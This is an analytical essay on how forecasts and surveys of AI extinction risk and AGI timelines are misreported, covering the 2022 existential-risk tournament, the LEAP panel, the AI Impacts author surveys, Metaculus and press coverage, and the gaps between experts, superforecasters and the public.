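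Other questions on the site are easy to misquote because they depend on a condition. In June 2026 the list gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would kill at least 95% of humanity. It also gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if there is a global catastrophe. If the chance of a global catastrophe were 20%, the chance that AI kills at least 95% of humanity would be 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30, or 1.5%. A writer who drops the conditions could report 30%, which is twenty times as high.

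### The tournament of 2022

The term "superforecaster" comes from political scientist Philip Tetlock's research into why some people predict world events better than others. The Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes them as two groups "with distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". The experts knew about dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the superforecasters had a record of accurate short-term forecasts.

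To find experts, the institute contacted organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. It then screened applicants by background. Of the 80 experts it chose, 32 specialised in AI, and the others worked on biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Most of the tournament's experts were therefore not AI experts, and the institute recruited the AI specialists partly through groups that already took existential risk seriously.

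Even the institute, which knows the difference between experts and superforecasters, has mixed up the sizes of the two groups. Two posts it wrote with Rose Hadshar give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gives 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, which matches the breakdown by specialism. The total is 169 either way, so the error does no harm.

The participants forecast alone and in teams, saw each other's arguments and could revise their numbers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to reach agreement by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, with cash prizes for accuracy. After months of this, the two groups still disagreed. The AI specialists' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The tournament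 counted it as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

The tournament's AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times higher than its superforecasters did. Reporting the superforecasters' 0.4% as the view of "experts" would make AI specialists look far calmer than they were, while most critics of such polls worry about the opposite distortion. None of the accounts of the tournament found for this topic mislabels the figure this way. Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog, introduces the superforecasters by their record and the domain experts by their fields.

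A follow-up in April and May 2023 grouped people by opinion instead. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes 11 "AI skeptics" and 11 "AI concerned" participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and only two were domain experts, so the label "AI skeptics" could mislead readers into thinking that most of them were AI researchers. The two groups were the same size by design, so the project can't measure how common either opinion is.

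### A panel that keeps its groups apart

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. That mix suits questions about AI's effect on jobs or government, but calling the group "AI researchers" would be inaccurate.

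Panellists answered the survey's eighth wave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the three groups separately, so readers can see how the results differ depending on which group is called experts.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which most panellists will agree AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 (median) | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |
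| Year by which AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

On AGI, it barely matters which of the first two groups a writer quotes. On relationships, the experts are much closer to the public than to the superforecasters, so a writer who counted superforecasters as experts would misstate the experts' view by 17 points. The experts also disagree with each other. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and about half from the uncertainty each person expressed.

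The AGI question is easy to misreport because it is about when more than half of the panellists will *agree* that AGI exists. It takes this form because somebody has to decide whether the forecast came true and there is no official test. So panellists were predicting their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. The institute's own specialists in probability have misdescribed a similar question. Comments under *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute corrected its first report after a reader objected. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose a given scenario, and the report had treated their answers as the probability of that scenario. Press reports also confuse shares of people with probabilities.

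In February 2026 the institute reported when superforecasters expected AI to beat their score on its forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for them and that the full report differed greatly from the blog post. It advised people to read the full report, which is sound advice even though the company has a commercial reason to play down AI that can replace its forecasters.

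### Why 2028 and 2050 don't contradict each other

In the summer of 2026, a newspaper could cite Metaculus to report that "experts expect general AI in 2028", or cite the institute's panel to report that they expect it in 2050. Only the second figure comes from people recruited as experts. But the 22-year gap can't all be due to who was asked, because the questions also differed.

Metaculus users gave a date of 2028 under the weaker definition and 2033 under the stronger one. The respondents were presumably mostly similar, so the change of definition alone moved the date by nearly five years. By contrast, the institute put the same question to the experts and superforecasters on its panel, and their answers differed by three years.

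The panel's definition of AGI sets different demands from either Metaculus definition. The system must be on sale, and it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks in that job. It also can't cost more than five times as much to run as human labour. A system could pass a school maths exam and master an old video game long before it outperformed a 90th-percentile tax lawyer within that cost limit. But it wouldn't need to build a model car, as Metaculus's "general AI system" must, so the panel's AGI could arrive before that system.

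The panel's date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' medians put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so that happens around 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people. Metaculus's question has no such condition and stays open until 2200. A fair comparison would therefore widen the gap, setting 2028 or 2033 against the late 2050s.

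Nobody has put the panel's exact question to Metaculus users, so the effects of different respondents and different definitions on that gap can't be completely separated. In the institute's survey, where the definition stays the same, experts and superforecasters differ by two or three years, and experts and the public by seven. If Metaculus users resemble superforecasters, the definition must explain most of the gap. But these users chose to answer a question about AGI, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to do that. If Metaculus users are much more excited about AI than either group on the panel, the difference in respondents could explain a lot more of the gap.

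A writer can avoid the problem by naming the source and the event being forecast. For example, the writer could say "Forecasters on Metaculus expect an AI that passes four specific tests by 2028" instead of "experts expect AGI by 2028".

### Ten thousand predictions

The clearest cases of Metaculus users being reported as experts are on websites that collect every AGI prediction they can find. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, publishes the best-known count. Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* (2025) analysed 8,590 predictions by scientists, leading entrepreneurs and the "community". By 2026 the total had reached 10,000, and Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* listed the sources: 11 surveys with more than 6,000 participants, 18 individual researchers, and 3,900 predictions from Manifold, Kalshi and Metaculus. So about 39% of the total comes from platforms that anyone can join.

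He calls all three platforms prediction markets, where people trade for profit or reputation. Metaculus says it isn't a prediction market. Its users submit their probabilities directly and don't buy shares or stake money.

The survey part of the count isn't made up entirely of AI researchers either. It includes the institute's 2026 survey of 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public. Dilmegani reports only the experts' dates from it, but doesn't say which respondents he counted towards the 6,000. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited about 550 people to their survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered, but Dilmegani writes that 550 did.

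Dilmegani separates surveys, individuals and platforms on his graph, and warns that entrepreneurs gain from interest in AI. But in the short answers at the top of the page, he says AGI will arrive between the late 2020s and the early 2030s, although most of the surveys he reviews put the date by which AGI is 50% likely between 2047 and 2061. The earlier dates come mainly from company heads and forecasting platforms. He also says AGI is inevitable "according to most AI experts", though 21% of respondents in one of the surveys he reviews, from 2019, said it would never happen.

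Dilmegani's count misstates some of the platform questions. He reports a 9% chance on Polymarket, another prediction market, that OpenAI *achieves* AGI by 2027, but the market he links to is about whether OpenAI will *announce* that it has. A company can announce AGI without having built it, and might well not announce it if it had.

Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* introduced the 2025 count as "thousands of expert opinions" and attributed the predictions to scientists, AI experts and entrepreneurs. It did not mention the "community", and so counted anonymous platform users as experts. According to its subheading, scientists generally expect AGI before 2040, but Dilmegani had written that surveys of AI researchers predicted it *around* 2040.

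Popular Mechanics covered the same count under the headline *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2025). The article quotes Dilmegani's description in full, including the mention of entrepreneurs and the community. It also shows that the six-month figure came from one man, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and not from the 8,590 predictions. Amodei has a doctorate in physics, so "scientist" is defensible, but the headline uses the plural, and most respondents in the analysis expected AGI within the next half-century.

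These two articles are the clearest cases found of forecasters being misreported as experts or scientists, and in both the forecasters were part of a mixed pool. The search found no article that attributes a date from Metaculus alone to AI researchers. Writers on AI timelines sometimes list Metaculus under "expert forecasters", but those who explain the phrase mean that its users are good at forecasting.

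Lists of "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe, mix their sources in a similar way. They tend to include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside company founders, journalists, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission and a live streamer. The numbers differ in whether they cover only extinction or any disaster that humanity can't undo, and in whether they apply to the next ten years or have no date. A few also assume that someone builds superintelligence first. Hinton has two entries, 10–20% after taking other people's views into account and more than 50% on his own impression. The people listed are there because they are famous or because an interviewer asked them, so an average of their numbers wouldn't represent the views of any group.

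### Is a good record worth more than expertise?

Forecasters can be worth quoting even on a technical subject, because specialists in many fields have understood how a system works but been bad at predicting when something will happen. Metaculus reports that events its crowd calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and that its Community Prediction scored in the 99.5th percentile of one large forecasting contest in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. A newspaper that wants the best available estimate of when AGI will arrive could reasonably prefer this crowd to a survey of researchers who have never checked whether their predictions came true.

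Forecasters' track records, though, are mostly on other kinds of questions. A forecaster gets feedback on an election within months, but nobody has ever scored a forecast of human extinction, and one that came true could never be scored. Metaculus also says that a crowd's errors cancel only if the whole group isn't biased in the same direction. Such a shared bias is hard to rule out among people who volunteered to make forecasts about AGI.

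The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. This weakens the case for preferring either group, and their accuracy so far doesn't show which group was right about extinction.

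Domain experts did better than superforecasters on one striking AI question, though not well. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Because the experts had given the event 3.7 times as much probability, someone who had thought both groups equally likely to have the better model of AI progress should have moved to about 79% for the experts on this question alone. The two groups did equally well across all 38 questions, and one surprise shouldn't count for too much, but it is a reminder that a superb record of forecasting world politics may not carry over to a field that changes as fast as AI.

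Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 20 minutes below both medians with more than seven months of the year left.

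Even if practised forecasters predict AI better than AI researchers do, a writer has good reason to say that the number came from forecasters, because their forecasting record is what makes it worth quoting. Calling them "AI experts" hides that record and claims a qualification many of them don't have. It also hides from readers that people who study AI and people who study prediction sometimes give estimates of the same danger that differ by a factor of eight.

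## Whether the swapped figures overstate what AI researchers believe

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers directly in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, so there is no need to infer their views from polls of other people. Readers who took the 36% for the opinion of the whole field probably didn't overestimate how many researchers take the danger seriously, but many readers misunderstood what those researchers expect to happen.

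### What AI researchers said when somebody asked them

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It paid respondents $50, and 2,778 took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed results two years later in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' methods *FAQ*, compared with about 5% for the NLP survey.

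About half of the respondents estimated how likely future progress in AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no date specified. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and 47% said at least 10%. The other half answered one of two variants, which either added "within the next 100 years" or specified that the outcome resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI.

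Nearly everyone also answered a broader question. They had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

Grace and colleagues write in one place that the 47% answered "at least" 10% and in another that they answered "greater than" 10%. The correct wording can only be "at least", because on the question about control, the equivalent share was 51% and the median was 10%. If 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.

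AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, gives the fullest account. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the undated question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same median and a mean of 18%.

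The median doubled in fourteen months, but a small change in opinion could have caused this, because people like round numbers and many answered exactly 5% or exactly 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents said 10% or more, so moving another 3% of respondents up to 10% would have been enough to double the median. The mean, which doesn't jump like this, rose by only about two points. Since fewer people responded in 2024, even that small rise may reflect who answered.

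Writers also misreport these surveys. IFLScience called the 5% from 2023 the "mean prediction", when the mean was three times as high, and described the results as what "the industry as a whole" thinks. Other headlines presented the 5% as the chance that AI could wipe out humanity, though the figure also covered disempowerment. AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of that probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence it was only a small part.

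### The figures side by side

| Survey | Respondents | Event | Period | Type of question | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | 327 authors of at least two recent NLP papers | AI decisions cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | Agreement that it is "plausible" | 36% of those who took a side agreed |
| Yale CEO Summit poll, 2023 | 119 chief executives | AI could destroy humanity | Five or ten years | Choice of three answers | 42% chose five or ten years |
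| AI author survey, 2023, undated version | 1,321 authors from six venues | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | Probability | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; 47% gave at least 10% |
| AI author survey, 2023, 100-year version | 655 authors | The same | Next 100 years | Probability | Median 5%; 41% gave at least 10% |
| AI author survey, 2023, control version | 661 authors | The same, through inability to control AI | None given | Probability | Median 10%; 51% gave at least 10% |
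| AI author survey, 2023, broad question | 2,704 authors | An extremely bad outcome (such as extinction), if high-level machine intelligence exists | The long run | Probabilities for five outcomes | Median 5%, mean 9%; 38% gave at least 10% |
| AI author survey, 2024, undated version | Authors from the same six venues | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | Probability | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

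The three extinction questions in the 2024 survey had 1,489 respondents combined. Of these, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The 36% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability, so the 31-point difference between them doesn't measure how much the borrowed figure overstated researchers' fears. The same goes for the difference between the 42% and the 5%.

The 42% of chief executives and the 41% of AI authors in the 100-year row are similar shares of people, but the two groups answered different questions. The executives considered the next five or ten years, and the authors considered the next hundred. The executives said only that AI *could* destroy humanity, while the authors in the 41% all gave the outcome they were asked about at least a one-in-ten chance. The authors' question also covers a future in which humanity survives under the permanent rule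 of machines, which the executives' question probably does not.

The closest match for the NLP researchers' 36% is also that 41%, because the periods are similar and both groups publish research. The five-point difference has at least four possible causes. The surveys asked about different events. A war that killed a billion people would count for the NLP researchers but not for the AI authors, since humanity would survive and could recover. We also don't know how likely something had to be before an NLP researcher called it "plausible". The NLP survey came before ChatGPT and the other one after it, and the 36% leaves out people who declined to take a side.

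Even within a single survey, a difference between two figures doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in belief. AI Impacts assigned its three extinction questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Yet the median answer was higher for the question about losing control of AI than for the one about AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause a disaster and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The share of respondents giving a probability of at least 10% differed by ten percentage points between the 100-year version and the loss-of-control version, twice the difference between the NLP researchers and the AI authors.

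The 2023 and 2024 results for the undated question are the only pair that allows a close to fair comparison, because the wording, venues and statistics are the same, although different people answered.

People are likely to make the same calculations with newer polls. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the 2024 AI author survey, 34% said a slower pace would make them most optimistic, and another 34% said a faster one. Opinion may well have moved a long way in two years, but preferring a slower pace isn't the same as wanting to stop, and the difference between the surveys also depends on whom each one reached.

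### Did the misreporting matter?

There is a decent case that the swap did little harm. Headlines would have been more alarming if they had used a real figure for AI authors instead of "a third of AI researchers". AI Impacts ran its second survey in the summer of 2022, overlapping with the NLP survey, and 48% of those who answered the broad question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. In the 2024 answers, 51% gave it at least a 10% chance and 26% gave it at least 25%. The NLP researchers' 36% falls between these, roughly as expected if people start calling an outcome plausible somewhere between a 10% and a 25% chance. The comparison is rough because the events differ, but it gives no sign that the borrowed figure exaggerated how many researchers take the danger seriously.

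Many optimists share the worry. In 2023, 68% of AI authors thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The NLP researchers also expressed both hope and worry.

This defence is much weaker for the Yale poll. A reader who takes the 42% for the view of AI experts will think the experts mean the next ten years, but none of the AI author questions in the table has so short a deadline. The authors' other answers suggest that most of them expected any such disaster to take longer. In 2023 their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies roughly 25% by 2033, the end of the executives' ten years. Multiplying that by the 9% mean for an extremely bad outcome gives about a 2% chance of one by 2033,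 even if it would follow as soon as the technology arrived. This estimate is crude, because it assumes that only high-level machine intelligence could do so much damage and that people who expect it sooner aren't also more pessimistic. But it suggests that much of the authors' worry may be about later years.

Sonnenfeld's poll, in which 42% of executives said AI "could" destroy humanity within ten years, doesn't show that executives were more frightened than researchers. Somebody who puts the risk at 2% can truthfully say "could", and if Sonnenfeld had asked AI researchers the same question, more than 42% might have agreed. The poll misleads readers who take "could" as a forecast and attribute that forecast to experts, though no known article explicitly attributes it to them.

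Experts have answered a five-year question, but it was about a much milder event. For Saeri and colleagues, a catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* summarises their result as a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI, although the panel gave more than 10% to each of 18 separate risks. If each risk were exactly 10% and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If they tended to happen together, it would be much nearer 10%. The panel didn't estimate the total, so NDTV's single figure has no basis in the study.

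A more serious complaint, which the surveys of AI authors support, is that writers turned "plausible" into something researchers expect. In December 2024 only 26% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a one-in-four chance, so at most 26% could have thought it more likely than not. The claim that over a third of AI experts believe AI "will" cause a catastrophe is therefore far from what AI authors say about the worst outcomes. They may think a lesser disaster much more likely, but these surveys don't show how many do. The 36% was a reasonable stand-in for the share of researchers who take the danger seriously, but a very bad one for the share who expect disaster.

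People who care about AI risk have their own reason to object to misattributions, because a critic who looks up "a third of AI researchers" and finds 327 people from one subfield may stop trusting even sound surveys on the subject. This is plausible, though there is little sign of it in the public argument over the 2023 survey. The critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* attacked AI Impacts' questions, funding and choice of conferences, and none mentioned the NLP researchers or the chief executives. The AI Impacts FAQ lists the main concerns its author knew of, and confusion with other polls isn't among them.

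### Can we trust the AI author surveys?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some made people assume high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey but regretted it, partly because it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

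The results don't fit these two explanations very well. The broad question, which included the assumption Dietterich dislikes, had a mean of 9%, while the undated extinction question, which lacked that assumption, had a mean of 16.2%. The version that named a mechanism, loss of control, had the highest median. If the assumption and the vagueness had inflated the answers, we'd expect the opposite pattern.

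An experiment that AI Impacts itself cites gives a better argument about framing. The experimenters gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than with an ordinary question. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the effect was so large. Until someone repeats the experiment with AI researchers, it is hard to be confident that the 5% or the 10% is a settled belief.

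Non-response is the other big worry, since 85% of the people invited in 2023 didn't take part. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was one of them. She suggested that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people keen to be heard. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people couldn't have known the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, so that median can't be due to enthusiasts for the subject. Nonresponse can also bias the estimates downward. People who took their first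 degree in Asia responded less often than average, and those who did respond gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

None of this covers people like Dietterich, who look at the questions and leave in disapproval. But AI Impacts says that only about 15% of the people who saw the questions left without answering, which is roughly 490 people. If all of them had answered below 10% on the undated question, the share giving at least 10% would have been 40% instead of 47%.

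Researchers who didn't answer the survey could make a bigger difference. In a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest. He estimates that if 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to the end of human control, the true share would be about 20% (more precisely, 18%), which he rightly calls a significant revision. The same correction would cut the 51% from 2024 to 26%. It would still be extraordinary for a quarter of the field to give that outcome at least a 10% chance, but the NLP researchers' 36% might then have overstated the worry.

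Scientific American also reports that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that puts great weight on the dangers of AI. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction. She says it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider the risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. Her critics mostly object to what the surveys ask and how people use the answers, which is a reason to run different surveys as well.

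In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the University College London team of O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) objects that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. When the team asked 4,260 researchers to name their single biggest worry, 3% named existential risk. That share is less striking than it looks, because the team sorted the answers into 51 categories and even the most common worry, malicious use, got only 10.6%. Another 4% fell under "alignment and control", a separate category that includes some of the fears behind existential risk.

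The two teams also disagree about the London survey's response rate. The London team reports 7.6% and AI Impacts reports 4%. Both numbers seem to be right. The London team wrote to 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, and it analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). For its own response rate of 15%, AI Impacts counted everyone who entered any answer, so it is fairer to compare that rate with a figure close to 7.6%.

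### A few employees as "AI researchers"

Writers can give a false picture of AI researchers without citing any poll. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* opened with the news that "AI researchers shook the world" by publicly acknowledging a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. The article soon narrows this to "Anthropic researchers" and names only one of them, Coxon, in connection with the warning. It then lists several famous people's estimates but cites no survey of researchers.

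Axios's opening sentence presents the views of a few laboratory employees as those of AI researchers. The sentence is literally true, since the employees are AI researchers, but "acknowledged" makes it sound as though the profession had finally admitted the risk. In surveys since 2016, AI authors had already been giving extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%. The news was that people from a leading laboratory stated the risk so bluntly and gave a ten-year deadline, which the author surveys can't confirm.

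Other outlets were more exact. Brown (2026) limits the claim to "some" researchers in the title *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explains that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade was his personal view, not Anthropic's.

Individual estimates are also hard to combine. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Hubinger's figure with two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, estimated about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly estimated 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving is also one of twelve current and former laboratory staff interviewed by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts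 and says they aren't a representative sample.

Laboratory staff may be more worried than other AI researchers. Portfolio notes that the 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because they now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. The author surveys therefore can't show whether Coxon and Hubinger are typical of their colleagues. A good survey of laboratory staff would be more useful than more quotations.

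Chatbots' answers could be the next figures reported as what AI experts believe. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI author survey's question. The 10% in its title is also the median answer AI authors gave in December 2024. The paper warns that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published expert polls, so anyone who treats the match as confirmation may be counting the same researchers twice.
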